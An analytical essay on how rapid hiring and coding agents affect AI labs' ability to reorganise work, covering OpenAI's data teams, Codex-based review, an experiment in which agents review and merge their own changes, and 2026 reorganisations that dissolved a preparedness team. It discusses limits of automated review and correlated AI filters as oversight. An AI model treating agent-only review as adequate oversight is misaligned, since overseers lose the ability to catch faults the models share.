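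Launching a new product also requires less agreement than changing how existing teams work. The duplicate libraries are a drawback of letting teams decide for themselves. Each team saved the time it would have spent agreeing on one library, but a later change to the company's security rules might have to be made six times. An agent could make those six changes easily, but somebody would still have to know that all six libraries exist and persuade their owners to accept the change.

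This is one engineer's view of a company that had barely begun to use coding agents. It is better evidence of how fast growth affects a lab than of how growth affects the adoption of agents.

### New staff and old habits

Newcomers have no old routine at the company to give up, an advantage that Brooks's law leaves out. At least 82 percent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined after the end of 2024, and the company was using Claude Code internally by February 2025, so most of its staff have hardly worked there without a coding agent. At Google, by contrast, the campaign for automated tests had to win over developers used to writing code without them.

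People bring habits from previous employers. At OpenAI, which enforced no company-wide style, French-Owen found libraries by engineers with ten years at Google next to throwaway code by new PhDs. In 2025, some recruits probably arrived with little experience of agents. By 2026, most programmers had used AI tools elsewhere, so hiring probably speeds up general use of these tools.

A growing lab can also hire people suited to jobs that have changed, while a company that isn't growing would have to retrain the people it has. Emma Tang, who leads OpenAI's applied data platform team, told Every, an online publication, that her team now hires only self-directed people with a strong sense of ownership, because models do more of the routine work.

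### More changes than the shared teams can check

Tang's team maintains the systems that move and analyze data for all of OpenAI's products. Its volume of pull requests rose five- to tenfold in a year. OpenAI's headcount grew much less, from about 3,000 in mid-2025 to at least 5,000 a year later, judging by the number of employees who used an internal data-analysis agent. The number of changes sent to the team per employee therefore rose roughly three- to sixfold, which means agents added far more to its work than hiring did.

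Many of the changes come from people who aren't engineers. Some of them create programs in Flink, a system for analyzing continuous streams of data, without knowing how Flink works. If a program fails, its author often can't help fix it, so Tang's team has to take over and, she said, becomes its only owner.

Agents therefore add dependencies between teams as well as increasing the number of changes. A salesperson who once had to ask an engineer for a custom app can now build one over a weekend, and the app depends on the shared data systems from then on. In the example of 530 teams, coordination per person stayed constant because each team depended on only five others. That assumption fails for a team whose systems anyone in the company can now build on.

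Engineers' higher output has also caused problems. The Information reports that many OpenAI engineers went from making two or three code changes a day to more than ten. Each change triggers thousands of hours of automated tests, spread over many computers, and the extra changes caused outages in the systems that manage the company's code.

One engineer using agents can now produce as many code changes as a department. *Astra vs. The Boys*, from the developers of the open-source software library Effect, describes an engineer whose agents opened 207 pull requests in three days. At OpenAI's old rate of two or three changes a day per engineer, that would have taken about 28 engineers. The project used up its quota of computers for automated tests, and its maintainers had to decide which changes to accept. If all 5,000 people at a lab run agents, the lab may feel much larger to those who review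 its code.

### Agents that take over some coordination

OpenAI's infrastructure teams have tried to use agents to handle the growing volume of code to review. Colleagues used to ask the team behind the data-analysis agent for changes on Slack. Within about six months, they were instead sending finished pull requests written by Codex for review. The team responded by writing Codex skills for testing, documenting and refining a change before submitting it. A separate Codex reviewer then checks the result, and the largest changes may go to more than a dozen subagents.

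People still look at every pull request this team receives. OpenAI's automatic reviewer is hard to evaluate, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by one of the reviewer's developers. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge its comments struggled to do so, because they weren't responsible for the code. Few people know a particular system well, and hiring more generalist engineers doesn't quickly change that.

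Another OpenAI team has handed much more of its work to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month experiment in which Codex wrote every line of an internal product, including its tests. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. According to Latent Space, when human attention became the bottleneck, the team stopped reviewing code directly and built systems that let agents review, fix and merge changes. It also built Symphony, a program that starts, supervises and coordinates large numbers of agents.

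Lopopolo's team and the data teams differed more in their problems than in their tools. Lopopolo's team began with an empty project that few people depended on. The data teams run systems that the whole company needs every day, so a bad change does much more damage. Most of what a large lab has to reorganize is more like the data teams' work, and the tenfold saving is Lopopolo's team's own estimate.

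Agents have also made some conversations unnecessary. One night, a researcher's coding agent reported on Slack that a data export had failed. While the researcher and the on-call engineer slept, the agent diagnosed the problem and had the data ready by morning. Tang's team has a bot that answers routine questions about permissions and broken data pipelines. OpenAI's researchers ask human colleagues for technical help less often than they used to. Written instructions for agents may also make it easier to train new engineers, because a new engineer's agent can follow the instructions from the first day.

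Writing those instructions takes time from the people who are already busiest. James Katz, the engineer who slept through the failed export, helped create a skill that lets approved colleagues get data from the export system without writing a database query. Within a couple of weeks, the skill accounted for more than half of the system's use. His team then had to handle unusual cases and write guidance for parts of the system that nobody had documented. The team had no spare staff, so this work displaced other infrastructure work, a small example of the dip in a J-curve.

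Venkat Venkataramani, OpenAI's vice president of applied infrastructure engineering, expects far more code to come. He argues that expanding the automated systems for testing and release would only let more code through, and he wants about ten successive filters for different kinds of problem. If each filter caught half of the remaining faults and the filters failed independently, only about one fault in 1,000 would get through. But if all ten used similar models, and those models couldn't detect a tenth of faults, about one in ten would get through however many filters OpenAI added. Someone who understands the system would still have to find those faults.

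### OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026

OpenAI has changed its management structure often. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles and departures had left some employees frustrated. Two Chinese summaries of the report differ slightly on the number of reorganizations so far that year. ifeng Tech's *OpenAI on the Eve of a Trillion-Dollar IPO* (2026) reports nearly six, and Long's *Turmoil Inside OpenAI Intensifies* reports nearly five. OpenAI replied that it works at an exceptional pace and isn't afraid to change its structure.

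Most of these changes concerned executives and the planned stock market listing, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI rebuilt its work around agents. They could even make it slower to do so. A team that gets a new manager every few months may have to argue again for the same change to its review process, and managers unsure of their own jobs have little reason to start a slow project.

However, some of the changes could speed up decisions. In July, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive was to take charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Later that month the company dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and gave senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Greg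 Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the aim was to integrate safety and security more deeply into model development.

DevOps is based on a similar idea, with developers and operations staff sharing responsibility. Fewer handovers between departments should mean less waiting. But a separate safety team can object to a launch without answering to the person who wants it, and a lab that gives up this independence to move faster may lose a useful check. According to Long, some people at the company were uneasy about the departures of safety staff.

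Control has also become more centralized. Brockman now runs OpenAI's daily operations, according to *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026). Chief research officer Mark Chen said the company has declared a "code red" several times, telling employees to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, Bloomberg, 2025). Leaders could use the same power to make every team adopt a new procedure at once. But the December 2025 code red came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best, and a lab that responds to rivals this way will probably postpone reorganizing its own work each time.

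### Whether the lag should lengthen

Headcount growth has not noticeably slowed the general adoption of new tools at OpenAI. Nearly all of its engineers had taken up Codex about six months after its release in 2025. In 2026, with a much larger workforce, almost everyone at the company was using the Codex desktop app within weeks of the release of GPT-5.5. The second switch was easier because many people already used Codex in another form. Even so, if growth made the company slower to pick up tools, that switch should have taken longer than it did.

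Headcount growth makes the lag harder to see in measured output, because more researchers should produce more progress with or without agents. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's acceleration. The headcounts give that view only limited support, since Anthropic roughly tripled in size during 2024 and has since grown about 2.7-fold a year, so its average growth rate did not rise after agents arrived. However, it may have done most of its hiring in 2026, and the totals don't show how many recruits were researchers.

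Revenue per employee is also a poor guide to how fast a lab adjusts to new tools. At Anthropic it rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, mainly because customers bought far more of its models.

A lab's size should matter mainly when work has to be reorganized, and the effect is likely to be uneven. A research team of ten that runs its own experiments can change its habits about as quickly in a company of 5,000 as in one of 500. Changes to shared code, approval rules and large training runs should take longer as a lab grows, because more teams depend on them and a few specialists have to check the results. Agents currently add to the delay for teams like Tang's because agents produce changes faster than anyone can take responsibility for them. If agents become reliable enough to take responsibility for the systems they build, including fixing them when they break, a lab could keep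 growing without its lag getting much longer. The OpenAI teams that run shared systems had not reached that point in mid-2026.
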